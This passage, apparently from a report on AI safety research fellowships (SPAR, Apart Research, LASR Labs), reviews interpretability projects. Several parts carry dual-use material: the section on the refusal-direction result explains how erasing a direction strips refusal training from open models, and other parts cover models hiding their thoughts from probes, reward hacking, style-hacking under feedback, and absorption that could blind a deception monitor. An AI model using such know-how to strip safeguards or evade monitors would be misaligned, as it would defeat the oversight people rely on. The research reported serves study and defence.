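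Interpretability projects on small open models may hardly need the money, which matters more for studies that use large models or paid human subjects. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), for example, came out of the Fall 2025 round and used paid participants recruited through Prolific, an online platform for finding study subjects. The team thanked SPAR for funding and help with recruiting, and said "the project would not have existed without them".

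A compute grant does not replace a stipend, because someone who needs to earn money in the evenings cannot join SPAR however much compute the project has. The low minimum of five hours a week makes this less of a problem, but a participant who works only that much has little time to learn the methods and contribute.

### Interpretability projects in Spring 2026

SPAR's announcement for Spring 2026 listed 18 projects in mechanistic interpretability. The final list has 19 with that label, or 14% of the total. Only seven have no other label, and the other 12 apply interpretability to another problem, such as detecting poisoned training data. A few projects that examine a model's internals lack the label, so the true share is slightly higher.

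Lange's project continues the work of his previous SPAR team, which built AI agents that explain single features inside a language model. The team used sparse autoencoders and cross-layer transcoders, a related tool that approximates part of the network's computation with features that can affect several later layers. In Spring 2026 he wanted to go from single features to circuits.

Lange's agents would work from attribution graphs, each made for a single prompt. Each node is a feature active on that prompt, and each arrow estimates how much one feature contributed to another. A graph may have thousands of nodes, too many for a person to read comfortably. The agents would look for the important groups of nodes, describe what each group does and suggest experiments to check the description.

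The experiments are essential because a language model can write a plausible story about almost any group of features. Suppose an agent claims that a group of nodes tracks whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the claim is right, suppressing that group should make the model choose the wrong verb form but leave most of its other abilities alone. An explanation that predicts this result in advance is much stronger evidence than one written after the result is known.

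Sriram Balasubramanian of the University of Maryland offered a similar project, but its aim was to monitor a model while it runs. Both projects would have newcomers automate the kind of routine analysis that has made interpretability a good field for them. That is probably still a good use of their time, since people who build such agents learn where the agents go wrong.

Other mentors took up questions from the camp. Rohan Gupta, an independent researcher, asked how well models can hide their thoughts from probes, which is close to what Skapars's team studied at the 2026 camp. Dmitry Manning-Coe proposed the temporal crosscoder, a new kind of sparse autoencoder for reasoning models. Nanda's warning about minor changes to autoencoders applies to this project unless existing autoencoders fail on reasoning models.

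### From attention heads to a refusal direction

The clearest example of what a SPAR interpretability project can lead to dates from when students ran the program. In December 2023, a team mentored by Nina Rimsky published *Refusal mechanisms*, a forum post about how Llama-2-7b-chat refuses harmful requests, as its developers trained it to do.

The team looked at attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information from one position in the text to another. This model has 1,024 of them. The participants used activation patching, the kind of copying from one prompt to another that the camp's punctuation team did with periods. If $a_i(x)$ is the output of head $i$ on a harmless prompt $x$, and $x'$ is a harmful prompt, then patching a set $S$ of heads means replacing

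$$a_i(x) \leftarrow a_i(x') \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

and letting the rest of the model continue as usual. With a small set of heads patched in this way, the model refused the harmless request.

This shows that the heads are sufficient to cause a refusal, but not that they are necessary, because other heads might produce a refusal when these are inactive. It also doesn't show whether the heads pass on a decision to refuse or only the information that the request is harmful, which later layers then act on. The participants said that their experiments did not give a full picture of the circuit, and concluded only that the problem looked tractable.

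Two of them, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso, continued the work. Arditi did so in Nanda's group at MATS, where a simpler idea that used some of the partial results replaced the plan to map the whole circuit. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, including Rimsky (by then Nina Panickssery) and Nanda, published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* at NeurIPS 2024. They found a direction for refusal by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, much as Nanda's exercise finds one for happiness. When they erased this direction from the activations throughout the model, using the same operation that the camp's deception team used on its probes, the model mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction instead, it refused harmless ones. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters,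 so the result is unlikely to be specific to Llama. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on refusal training to make an open model safe, because a person who has the weights can undo much of that training with simple linear algebra.

The camp team had to repeat the erasure many times before its probes failed. This is compatible with the refusal result, because Arditi and his co-authors tested whether the model would still refuse, while the camp team tested whether a probe could still find any trace of deception. A model that has lost its refusal direction may still represent a request as harmful in other ways, and a new probe might well detect this.

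In Spring 2026, Arditi returned to SPAR as a mentor. He offered a project in which one model learns to bring out strange behavior in another, with a reward based on the second model's activations.

### Do most projects lead to papers?

SPAR says that most of its projects lead to published papers or preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review) with participants as co-authors. In support, it lists a selection of research, some of which it says has been accepted at NeurIPS and at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. We can't tell from this what share of the projects led to a paper.

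The claim was already on the website before the Fall 2025 round had ended, so it must rest mostly on earlier and smaller rounds. For Fall 2025 alone, "most" would mean more than 40 papers. Two papers from 2026 credit SPAR by name: the study of human-AI complementarity and *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, which is about models that get a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Neither is about interpretability. Two papers are not enough to establish the claim, but they don't refute it, since teams may leave SPAR out of their acknowledgments or take a long time to publish. The complementarity paper appeared five months after its round ended.

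The refusal project shows another difficulty with counting. At SPAR, the team produced a forum post, which is neither a published paper nor a preprint in the usual sense. The NeurIPS paper came later and owed a lot to MATS. Both programs could reasonably count the paper as a success, and anyone who adds up their papers would count it twice.

AI Safety Camp's record suggests that SPAR's claim is ambitious. The camp listed about one paper for every nine teams in its first eight editions. But SPAR's mentors, who often write papers for a living, choose projects that fit their own research and can finish a draft after the participants leave. SPAR also counts preprints, which are much easier to produce than accepted papers. A rate several times the camp's would not be surprising, but SPAR has not given enough evidence for a rate above 50%.

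The claim also fits some kinds of project better than others. About a third of the Spring 2026 projects were in policy and governance, and several of these were never meant to produce a paper. One team was to write one-page briefs on AI security for French officials. The claim is more plausible in interpretability, where people routinely post preprints. Every team already has to hand in a final report, so Kairos could settle the question fairly easily by publishing a list of each round's projects, including those that produced nothing, with links to any resulting work.

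## Apart Research: a fellowship entered through weekend hackathons

Apart Research is a nonprofit that started in 2022. People apply to its main fellowship by entering one of its weekend hackathons, which it calls sprints, and the report they hand in at the end is their application, according to Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community*. There is no application form, whereas SPAR applicants answer written questions and are then chosen by mentors.

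Apart argues that a weekend's work shows more than a CV, and that nearly anyone can spare a weekend. In a November 2025 fundraising post, it said it wanted people with experience in fields such as physics, biology and software engineering, who may be curious about AI safety but unwilling to leave a job to find out whether they are good at it. It seems to reach them, since its participants had a median of 4.3 years of professional experience and only 26% were students. Sprints run about once a month, so someone who does badly in one can soon try again, whereas a rejected SPAR applicant may wait half a year.

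Apart teams also choose their own question within the sprint's theme and keep it through the fellowship. At SPAR, participants join a mentor's project, and at AI Safety Camp they join a project lead's.

### From a weekend to a paper

A sprint lasts 48 hours. People take part on Discord or at local sites and can join halfway through. According to Apart Research's *apart sprints*, Apart supplies starter code and project ideas, and its staff answer questions. Before some sprints, it also holds brainstorming sessions so that people can arrive on Saturday with a team and an idea. Each team hands in a short research report.

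Apart usually invites the best 5 to 20% of projects to the Studio, a stage it added in late 2024. Before that, teams went straight from a sprint to the fellowship. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes two steps. The team first spends about two weeks turning its report into something it can publish, such as a blog post. It can then spend about four weeks writing an optional research proposal, which may become part of a grant application. Teams mostly direct themselves, but they can book feedback sessions with Apart's staff, and each member fills in a five-minute progress form every week. Apart sometimes invites reliable people to join another team even if it turns down their own proposal.

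About 40% of Studio participants go on to the fellowship, which takes another four to six months and should end in a workshop or conference paper with the fellows as lead authors. Apart asks for at least 10 hours a week, which comes to 120 to 240 hours over the 12 to 24 weeks it elsewhere gives as the fellowship's length. This is about the same as the upper half of SPAR's range. Fellows get computing power and help with travel to conferences, but normally no stipend.

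Each team has a research project manager, who sets deadlines, helps fellows apply for outside funding and tries to get the paper to a publishable standard. Managers need not be experts in the team's subject. One manager on Apart's staff in mid-2025 had a doctorate in bioengineering and had previously run a program for the Royal Society. Outside experts contribute much less. When Apart Research asked for money in early 2024 to pay senior mentors, it budgeted 200 hours for 30 fellows over six months. That is less than seven hours per fellow, an amount of time a SPAR mentor may spend on a team in one week.

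This is Apart's answer to the shortage of supervisors, and it could grow much further than SPAR's, since there are many more good project managers than senior safety researchers. But a manager who can keep a team on schedule may not notice that its research question has already been answered. In the same proposal, Apart listed poor research taste among fellows as a way the program might fail, and relied on mentors and collaborators to prevent it. Apart's early interpretability papers are weak evidence that managers are enough, because Fazl Barez, an established interpretability researcher at Oxford, co-authored most of them.

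### What the funnel numbers show

In November 2025 Apart reported more than 5,000 sprint participants, 485 reports, 105 fellows and 22 peer-reviewed papers. That is about one report for every ten participants, one fellow for every 48 participants and one paper for every five fellows, though all three ratios are easy to misread.

The number of participants probably includes more than 1,000 people in a sprint under way that same weekend, which had not yet produced any reports. Excluding them, there was one report for about every eight participants. Teams write the reports, so if the average team had four people, about half of the participants finished a report, which is respectable for an event that anyone can join and leave.

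The number of fellows was out of date. Apart Research had already reported the same 105 fellows and 22 papers in mid-2025, when it had 3,500 participants, or one fellow for every 33. The apparent drop to one in 48 therefore isn't evidence that the fellowship became harder to enter. Many people join a sprint without wanting a fellowship, and some fellows enter through partner organizations, so Apart's own rates give a better idea of the odds. If 5 to 20% of projects reach the Studio and 40% of those continue, 2 to 8% of projects lead to a fellowship.

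Fellows write papers together, so one paper for every five fellows may not be a low rate. If they worked in teams of four, 105 fellows would make about 26 teams, and 22 papers would mean that most teams published one. If they worked in teams of two, fewer than half would have published. Apart would need to release the number of teams to show which is closer to the truth. These figures also don't show whether sprints select the right people. To show that, Apart would need to follow the people it turned away.

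By October 2026, Apart Research's *About* gave much larger totals.

| | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprints | 19 | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 1,248 | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Reports or projects | 209 | not given | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | 24 | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Papers | 3 | 22 | 22 | 60+ |

The increase in projects is hard to believe at first. Between the last two dates, Apart gained about 3,700 participants and 1,200 projects, or one project for every three people, up from one for every ten earlier. Perhaps more people finish now that AI agents can write the code for a weekend project, but Apart may also have changed what it counts, from research reports to anything submitted. The paper counts are not comparable either, because the 22 papers were peer-reviewed and the 60 are described only as "publications". In an undated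 job advertisement, Apart mentions more than 30 peer-reviewed papers, so many of the 60 may be preprints.

The number of fellows, however, has hardly changed since mid-2025. Apart nearly ran out of money that June. It was budgeting for eight full-time staff at the time, but by November it had about four and said it could not take all the qualified people it found. Adding participants to a sprint takes little extra work, but every fellowship team needs some of a manager's time, so Apart's bottleneck has moved from mentors to managers.

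### The neuron that predicts "an"

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo won one of Apart's interpretability hackathons with *We Discovered An Neuron* and published a longer version in February 2023. The longer version has more votes than any other post in *Apart Research*, LessWrong's list of posts connected with the organization.

They asked how GPT-2 predicts when to write "an" instead of "a". The right article depends on the word after it, but the model writes one word at a time and must produce the article first. They had trouble finding a prompt where the model would predict "an", and moved from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Large to get one. In the prompt that worked, someone picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree and picks something there. The model gave "an" a probability of 64%.

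Each of GPT-2 Large's 36 layers has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), whose 5,120 neurons work on one position at a time. Miller and Neo first checked after each layer how strongly the model favored "an" over "a", and found a big jump at the MLP of layer 31. They then changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer "a", and copied activations from the apple prompt into the lemon prompt one layer at a time. They scored each copy by how much of the original preference it brought back:

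$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}{D_{\text{apple}} - D_{\text{lemon}}}$$

Here $D$ is the model's score for "an" minus its score for "a". Copying the whole MLP of layer 31 gave an $R$ of 0.49. Copying its neurons one at a time showed that neuron 892 alone gave 0.50. The other 5,119 neurons together added nothing, presumably because their effects canceled out.

This was still only one prompt, so they ran about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The neuron's weights explain why. The model scores a token $t$ roughly by multiplying its final activations $h$ by that token's vector $e_t$. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w$ adds $a\,w$ to $h$, so it raises the token's score by

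$$a\,(w \cdot e_t)$$

For neuron 892, $w \cdot e_t$ was far larger for "an" than for nearly every other token. In effect, the neuron adds the word "an" to the activations.

Miller and Neo used this product to look for similar neurons. Their first search found a neuron for "though" that also predicted "however". They then required pairs in which the neuron matched its token much better than it matched any other token, and no other neuron matched that token nearly as well. The neurons in the five pairs scoring highest on this test all behaved much like the "an" neuron.

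This is a very good result for a project that began in a weekend. The experiment on the prompt, the correlation in ordinary text and the weights all agree, and each could have contradicted the others. But the result explains only the last step. The neuron makes the model write "an" once an earlier part of the model has predicted that "apple" is coming, and Miller and Neo could say only that the attention heads of layer 26 seemed to be involved in that prediction. Two years later, the AI Safety Camp team that looked for planning in Gemma studied much the same question. The search also favored tidy neurons, and five tidy ones out of about 184,000 are little evidence of how the rest behave.

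Most interpretability researchers have since moved from single neurons to features, because few neurons have one clear meaning. Neo kept working on neurons for a while. In 2024, he published a paper with Shay Cohen and Fazl Barez on how attention heads and MLP neurons interact, at EMNLP, a large language-processing conference. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, still cites it.

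Another early sprint project became Neuron2Graph, a tool that takes a text that activates a neuron, removes the words that don't affect the activation, and swaps the remaining ones to see what else the neuron responds to. Alex Foote, a data scientist, went on to write a paper on it for a 2023 workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Apart Research hosts the code for Neuron2Graph and for DeepDecipher, which lets people look up individual neurons.

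### How a small transformer adds

Philip Quirke worked in IT and had no AI experience when he came to Apart. He and Barez trained a single-layer transformer to add whole numbers and worked out how it did so. Apart hosts the project's code and names Quirke among its success stories.

Quirke and Barez found that the model works out the digits of the answer in parallel, with a separate stream for each one, whereas people usually add from right to left and carry as they go. The model's method works for most sums, but it did badly on the rare ones where one carry sets off another, such as 445 + 555. There, the last column gives 10, its carry turns the 9 in the middle column into another 10, and that carry does the same in the first column. A stream that accounts for carries only from the columns closest to its own gets such a sum wrong.

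So Quirke and Barez could use the mechanism to explain which sums the model would fail on. This is close to the standard that Sharkey and colleagues set for interpretability, which few studies of language models meet. They could do this because the model was tiny and only did addition. Nobody can yet reverse-engineer a whole language model this way, and in most later work researchers look for the features behind one behavior at a time.

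### What a model learns from feedback

Developers usually end a chatbot's training by using human feedback to make it more likely to give answers people prefer. In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model trained this way learns the preferences behind the feedback or something slightly different. Four of the seven authors gave Apart as their affiliation, and Apart listed the work among its fellows' results.

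They needed a case where they knew the right answer, so they used VADER, a public word list in which human raters scored each word from −4 (very negative) to +4 (very positive). They trained three small language models to continue film reviews, with a reward based on the ratings $V(t)$ of the words $t$:

$$\text{reward} = \text{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_t V(t),\, -10,\, +10\Big)$$

"Clip" means that the reward could never go above 10 or below −10. They then took the five MLP layers that had changed most in training, ran their activations through sparse autoencoders, and joined the reconstructions into one long list $A(x)$ for each word $x$. To get a signal from these lists, they wrote sentences in sets of three that differed in one word, such as a film that was great, okay or awful, and measured how far the positive and negative versions were from the neutral one:

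$$\Delta^+ = \lVert A(x^+) - A(x^0) \rVert, \qquad \Delta^- = -\lVert A(x^-) - A(x^0) \rVert$$

A linear probe learned to predict these values from $A(x)$. If the model had learned the ratings accurately, the probe's predictions should match them.

The two rankings mostly didn't match. Their correlation (Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.093 for the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. A $\tau$ of 0.093 means that the probe puts two random words in the right order about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, though Marks and colleagues emphasized that this result was statistically significant. The probes were far better at telling positive words from negative ones, with 76 to 92% correct. This accuracy is hard to reconcile with the low correlations. If about half the words were positive, getting the sign right that often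 would push $\tau$ above 0.3, so the two results probably come from different sets of words.

In a second experiment, they trained four models to be helpful and harmless, and trained the same four to be toxic. The probes could tell rewarded text from penalized text at least 99.8% of the time. This result may show less than the first, despite the higher accuracy, because the labels for the toxic models were simply reversed, so a probe that recognized toxic text would do equally well on both. A model may recognize toxic text before it gets any feedback, much as GPT-2 Small already represents happiness in Nanda's exercise. The evidence would be much stronger if the same probes did worse on the models from before the feedback.

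The most direct evidence comes from a test in which GPT-4 used descriptions of the features to pick out those relevant to the film-review task. Switching these features off slightly lowered the average reward in two models, from 1.95 to 1.69 and from 2.07 to 1.96, and left it at 1.43 in the third. The team acknowledged that it had not explained how the features work together, and that sparse autoencoders sometimes merge several features into one. Neo, a team member, co-wrote one of the studies cited for this problem.

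### Style over honesty

Neo returned to the question two years later with three researchers in Groningen. The main difficulty in the earlier study was that feedback training changes weights throughout the model, and nobody can read those changes. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) avoided this by leaving the model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on that could influence the model only by turning the features of a sparse autoencoder up or down. Whatever the add-on learned would then be readable as a list of features with descriptions.

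At one layer of the model, the add-on computes a number $u_i$ for each feature $i$ from the activations $h$, and sets it to zero unless it is larger than a threshold $\tau_i$:

$$u = W_a h + b_a, \qquad v_i = \text{sign}(u_i)\,\text{ReLU}(|u_i| - \tau_i)$$

A positive $v_i$ strengthens the feature, a negative one weakens it, and zero leaves it unchanged. The autoencoder's decoder turns $v$ back into activations, which the add-on adds to $h$. The team trained the add-on on pairs of answers, one of which raters had preferred, to make the model give the preferred answer a higher probability. By this measure, the add-on did nearly as well as ordinary training for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and slightly better for a 9-billion-parameter one.

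Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions. Some were about style, such as punctuation, lists and headings, and others were about what the team called alignment, such as honesty and safety. They then blocked the add-on from using each group in turn. In the smaller model, the training loss (lower is better) rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style features, but only to 2.63 without the alignment features. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the smaller model and nearly six times as much in the larger one. The features the add-on strengthened most in the smaller model included one for dashes. The team used the term "style-hacking" to mean that the add-on had learned how preferred answers look and reproduced that style.

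It is less certain that ordinary feedback training does the same, because the add-on badly damaged the models. The larger model went from solving 76% of a set of school math problems to none, whereas it solved 78% after ordinary training. Its win rate in a comparison of open-ended answers fell from 35% to 0.2%. A method that does this much harm may rely on shortcuts that ordinary training doesn't take. With a new add-on trained without the style features, the larger model solved 19% of the math problems and had a win rate of 5.6%, so style explains some of the damage but not most of it. The sorting was also rough, because the language model's labels agreed only moderately with people's.

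In November 2025, Apart listed a spotlight at the NeurIPS 2025 interpretability workshop among its successes, very likely for this paper. In *Mechinterp Spotlight*, Lichkovski (2025) announced that a collaboration by the same four people had received a spotlight. Neo was by then a research engineer at Singapore's AI safety institute and advised Apart's teams part-time. He is the only one of the four who gave Apart as an affiliation, so the other three may not have been fellows. If so, the paper is better evidence for what experienced advisors add than for what a fellowship can do without them.

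### Partners and a new research focus

Apart has also run interpretability sprints for companies. In one, participants tested tools from Goodfire, which builds software for examining models. Another was for Martian, whose routers select which AI model should answer a given request, and the task was to work out how such routers do this. Fifteen people attended the Martian sprint's Toronto site, according to Trajectory Labs' *Hackathon*, the notice for that site. Martian later hired Quirke and several others from Apart for a new interpretability team.

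The Martian sprint also led into what Apart calls a partnered fellowship, in which the partner chooses the research questions and provides the mentors, while Apart handles recruitment, project management and computing. Projects take about 16 weeks. Some partners recruit directly, without a sprint. Partnered fellowships are much closer to SPAR's approach than to Apart's original one, because participants no longer bring the idea and an expert in the subject supervises them. The partnered fellowship that Apart advertised with Atlas Computing in May 2026 was about how to specify exactly what software should do and how to check that a specification is right, and had nothing to do with interpretability.

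Apart's own research has also moved away from interpretability. In 2025 Apart Research called the idea that it focused on the subject a misunderstanding. It explained that most of its earliest papers were about interpretability because its research director at the time worked on it, and he had since left. Apart prefers topics that few others study. It admitted that this makes fundraising harder, because funders tend to call for research on topics that are already popular.

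By then its best-known paper was DarkBench, a test of whether chatbots use manipulative design tricks on users, which ICLR accepted for an oral presentation in 2025. In October 2026 Apart said its research focused on harmful manipulation by advanced AI. Most of its scientists and engineers now have backgrounds in evaluation, which tests what models can and will do, and two have worked at or with the UK AI Security Institute. Fellows can still bring an interpretability idea from a sprint, but they will probably have to look outside Apart for someone who can judge it.

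## LASR Labs: full-time teams that write one paper in thirteen weeks

LASR Labs wants every newcomer to leave with a finished paper. In the call for its winter 2027 cohort, it said that a published result is evidence that someone can do research, and contrasted itself with programs that focus on individual mentoring or open-ended exploration. It also thinks that three or four people working full-time can do more rigorous work, and that they keep one another on schedule.

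Part-time remote programs can rarely offer this. A SPAR participant who gets stuck may wait until the weekly meeting for an answer that someone at the next desk could give in a minute. AI Safety Camp listed only about one paper for every nine teams. But LASR's participants have to give up three months of work or study and move to London if they don't already live there.

The hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted a colleague's recommendation more than a publication, so LASR may overrate the paper. But a supervisor who has worked with someone for three months can write a well-informed recommendation. So LASR's approach could work even if its explanation of why it works is partly wrong.

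### From AI Safety Hub Labs to LASR

The program was much closer to SPAR in 2023, when it was called AI Safety Hub Labs. That summer, AI Safety Hub put early-career researchers into groups of three to five, each under a more senior researcher, for twelve weeks. It could not afford to pay the participants, who could work part-time or full-time. The goal was already a preprint in the style of a machine learning paper, but the organizers had mainly wanted to get people started in AI safety, and the quality of the research surprised them. An early grant to the program, of £37,359 according to Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*, was for matching students with mentors.

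Only one of the five projects in 2023 was clearly about interpretability. The team studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe for truth without labels for which statements are true. The researcher writes two versions of each statement, calling it true in one and false in the other, and looks for a direction along which the two versions get opposite scores. The team found another training objective that led to nearly the same probes. It favors a direction along which the two versions are far apart while the midpoint between them stays about the same from one statement to the next. This makes it clearer what CCS looks for. But the team had to use labeled data to tune a setting in the new objective, and the main attraction of CCS is that it needs no labels.

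In 2024 the program took its present name and became full-time and in person. Participants worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office that MATS's leadership had co-founded in September 2023, according to MATS's *Summer 2023*. In its call for summer 2024, LASR Labs offered travel expenses and two meals each weekday but did not mention a stipend. By spring 2025, it had added a thirteenth week and was paying £11,000. The stipend stayed the same through the summer 2026 cohort and rises to £15,000 for winter 2027, or about £1,150 a week, plus food, office space and flights.

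This makes LASR much more expensive than the other three programs. Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program* reports one grant of £230,010, about six times what AI Safety Camp raised for its whole 2026 edition. At the old stipend rate, the grant would have paid for 20 stipends and left almost nothing for staff.

### Thirteen weeks

Participants spend the first week, which LASR calls week 0, reading and criticizing proposed projects. LASR does this because equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, so choosing the question is often the most valuable decision in research. At the end of the week, participants say which projects they prefer, and LASR matches them into teams of three or four. In 2023, everyone got one of their top choices.

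SPAR's applicants also choose among projects, but from written descriptions before they join, and probably with nobody to argue with. Week 0 gives LASR's participants some practice in research taste, though a week is short for a skill that takes years to learn. They also learn to compare questions somebody else thought of, which is easier than finding one. Participants in 2024 had about twelve proposals to choose from. LASR now describes the number as "a handful", which leaves less room for taste to matter.

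The teams have the remaining twelve weeks to write a paper and submit it as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. A preprint is enough, so every team can meet this goal. The supervisor guides the research, and LASR's staff manage the project and run workshops on writing and engineering. In 2024 the staff also offered machine learning lessons and pair programming. The list of support for winter 2027 has guidance on automating research instead of these, presumably because AI agents now write much of the code. A team works roughly 1,600 to 2,100 hours over the thirteen weeks.

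LISA also houses Apollo Research, the ARENA bootcamp and other programs, so participants meet possible employers and collaborators at lunch. The 2024 cohort rated their likelihood of recommending LASR at 9.25 out of 10 on average. One participant praised a "very hands-on" supervisor. LASR selected the testimonials, but the rating suggests that few people regretted coming.

Most supervisors come from Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo and British universities. At least one started on the other side: Felix Hofstätter, a participant in 2023, now supervises from Apollo. (LASR says that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security.)

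### The latent that missed "short"

In 2024 Joseph Bloom of Decode Research supervised a team that tested whether SAE latents represent the concepts they appear to represent. Researchers usually name a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. This cannot reveal texts where the latent should activate but doesn't, because those texts are not among the ones they look at.

To find such gaps, a researcher needs a property whose correct value is always known. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed words with their first letters and left the model to fill in the first letter of the last word. They trained a linear probe for each letter of the alphabet on the activations at that word. They then looked for latents that detected first letters too in Gemma Scope, a large collection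 of SAEs that Google DeepMind had released for this model.

Latent 6510 in layer 3 looked like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and recall (the share of S-words it detects), was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell "short" and the probe classified it correctly. Latent 1085 activated instead. It responds to variants of "short", such as "SHORT", and anyone who looked at its strongest examples would say it stands for that word.

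Latent 1085 also carries the information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction (1 would mean the same direction and 0 unrelated ones), about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But latent 1085 is about five times as strong on "short", so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the activations as latent 6510 normally would.

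The team then checked whether the model uses this. They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct letter $y$ to the other 25:

$$m = g_y - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \neq y} g_l$$

where $g_l$ is the model's score for the letter $l$. Switching off latent 1085 lowered $m$ far more than switching off any other latent. This was not yet conclusive, because the latent also identifies the word, and later layers might look up the spelling of "short" once they know which word it is. So the team removed the "starts with S" direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Switching off what remained of the latent had no significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the part of latent 1085 that points toward "starts with S".

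Chanin and colleagues call this **feature absorption**. The specific latent has absorbed the general feature, so the general latent has an exception that nobody would guess from its label. The exception is harmless for spelling. But suppose a developer monitors a model with a latent for deception, and one common kind of deception has its own latent. The general latent might then fail to activate in those cases, even though it was correct on every example the developer checked.

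### Why training rewards absorption

Absorption might seem to be a sign of insufficient training, but it actually lowers the loss that the SAE is trained to minimize. The appendix to the paper has a short proof. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short", at right angles to each other and both of length 1. Every text with $f_2$ also has $f_1$, since "short" always starts with S. Now take an SAE with two latents and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of absorption:

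$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(f_2 \cdot h)$$

$$\hat{h} = z_1 f_1 + z_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1)$$

For a word such as "snake", the activations are $h = f_1$. Then $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, and the reconstruction is correct. For "short", $h = f_1 + f_2$, so $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the reconstruction is

$$\hat{h} = (1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$$

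This is also correct, whatever the value of $\delta$. But the SAE also pays a penalty for the total strength of its latents. If a share $p_{11}$ of inputs have both features and a share $p_{10}$ have only the first, the average penalty is proportional to

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent is completely off for "short". If 5% of inputs have both features and 20% have only the first, full absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 and costs nothing in accuracy.

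The proof allows the direction of the second latent to grow longer as $\delta$ increases, but many SAEs keep all such directions at length 1. Absorption still lowers the total latent strength under that constraint. At $\delta = 1$, the second latent would need a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, to reconstruct "short", while two separate latents would need a total of 2.

The team also trained small SAEs on artificial activations with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the team made one feature (the specific one) occur only alongside another (the general one), absorption appeared between those two, and the other two were unaffected. Absorption was less extreme under more realistic conditions. When the strength of the general feature varied a little, its latent usually stayed on in the shared cases, but at about 0.2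 instead of 1. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent stayed on at 0.67. Real features probably vary in strength and have exceptions, so partial absorption may be more common than the clean case of "short".

### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues needed a way to count absorption automatically. They first had to exclude feature splitting, a more harmless effect in which two latents share a feature in a sensible way. In one SAE, for example, one latent detects words with a lowercase "l" and another detects words with a capital "L". To identify these splits, the team kept adding latents to the set for a letter as long as each one raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

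They then collected the words that the probe classified correctly but for which every latent in the set was off. For each of these words, they estimated how much switching off each remaining latent would lower $m$. They counted a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect beat the next one by at least 1.0 and had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is

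$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{cases of absorption}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

The team found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested. These included hundreds from Gemma Scope, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each, and some it had trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once, so making SAEs bigger seems unlikely to solve the problem. None of the SAEs matched the linear probes at detecting first letters.

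The team thinks its measure probably undercounts absorption, because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature together. That is likely, but the measure could also overcount. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so about one random direction in nine would pass the threshold of 0.025 by chance. The measure therefore relies mainly on its effect-size condition to exclude false cases. A latent could meet that condition by passing information about the word's identity to later layers, a possibility the team ruled out for "short" but did not check for each counted case. The measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will write its answer.

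### Plateaus and jumps

Stefan Heimersheim, then at Apollo Research, supervised a team that studied how small changes to a model's activations affect its output. Interpretability researchers often make such changes, as in Nanda's happiness exercise. Heimersheim and a colleague had already seen in GPT-2 that, as the change grows, the output sometimes hardly moves at first and then shifts abruptly. The LASR team wanted to find out how general this was.

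In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) worked with the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They took two prompts, recorded the residual stream at the last word after the first layer, and called the two lists $A$ and $B$. They then moved from one to the other in a straight line:

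$$X(\alpha) = A + \alpha\,(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At each of 50 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$, they put $X(\alpha)$ into the model in place of $A$ and let the remaining layers run. If $F$ stands for those layers, the change in the output is

$$d(\alpha) = \lVert F(A) - F(X(\alpha)) \rVert$$

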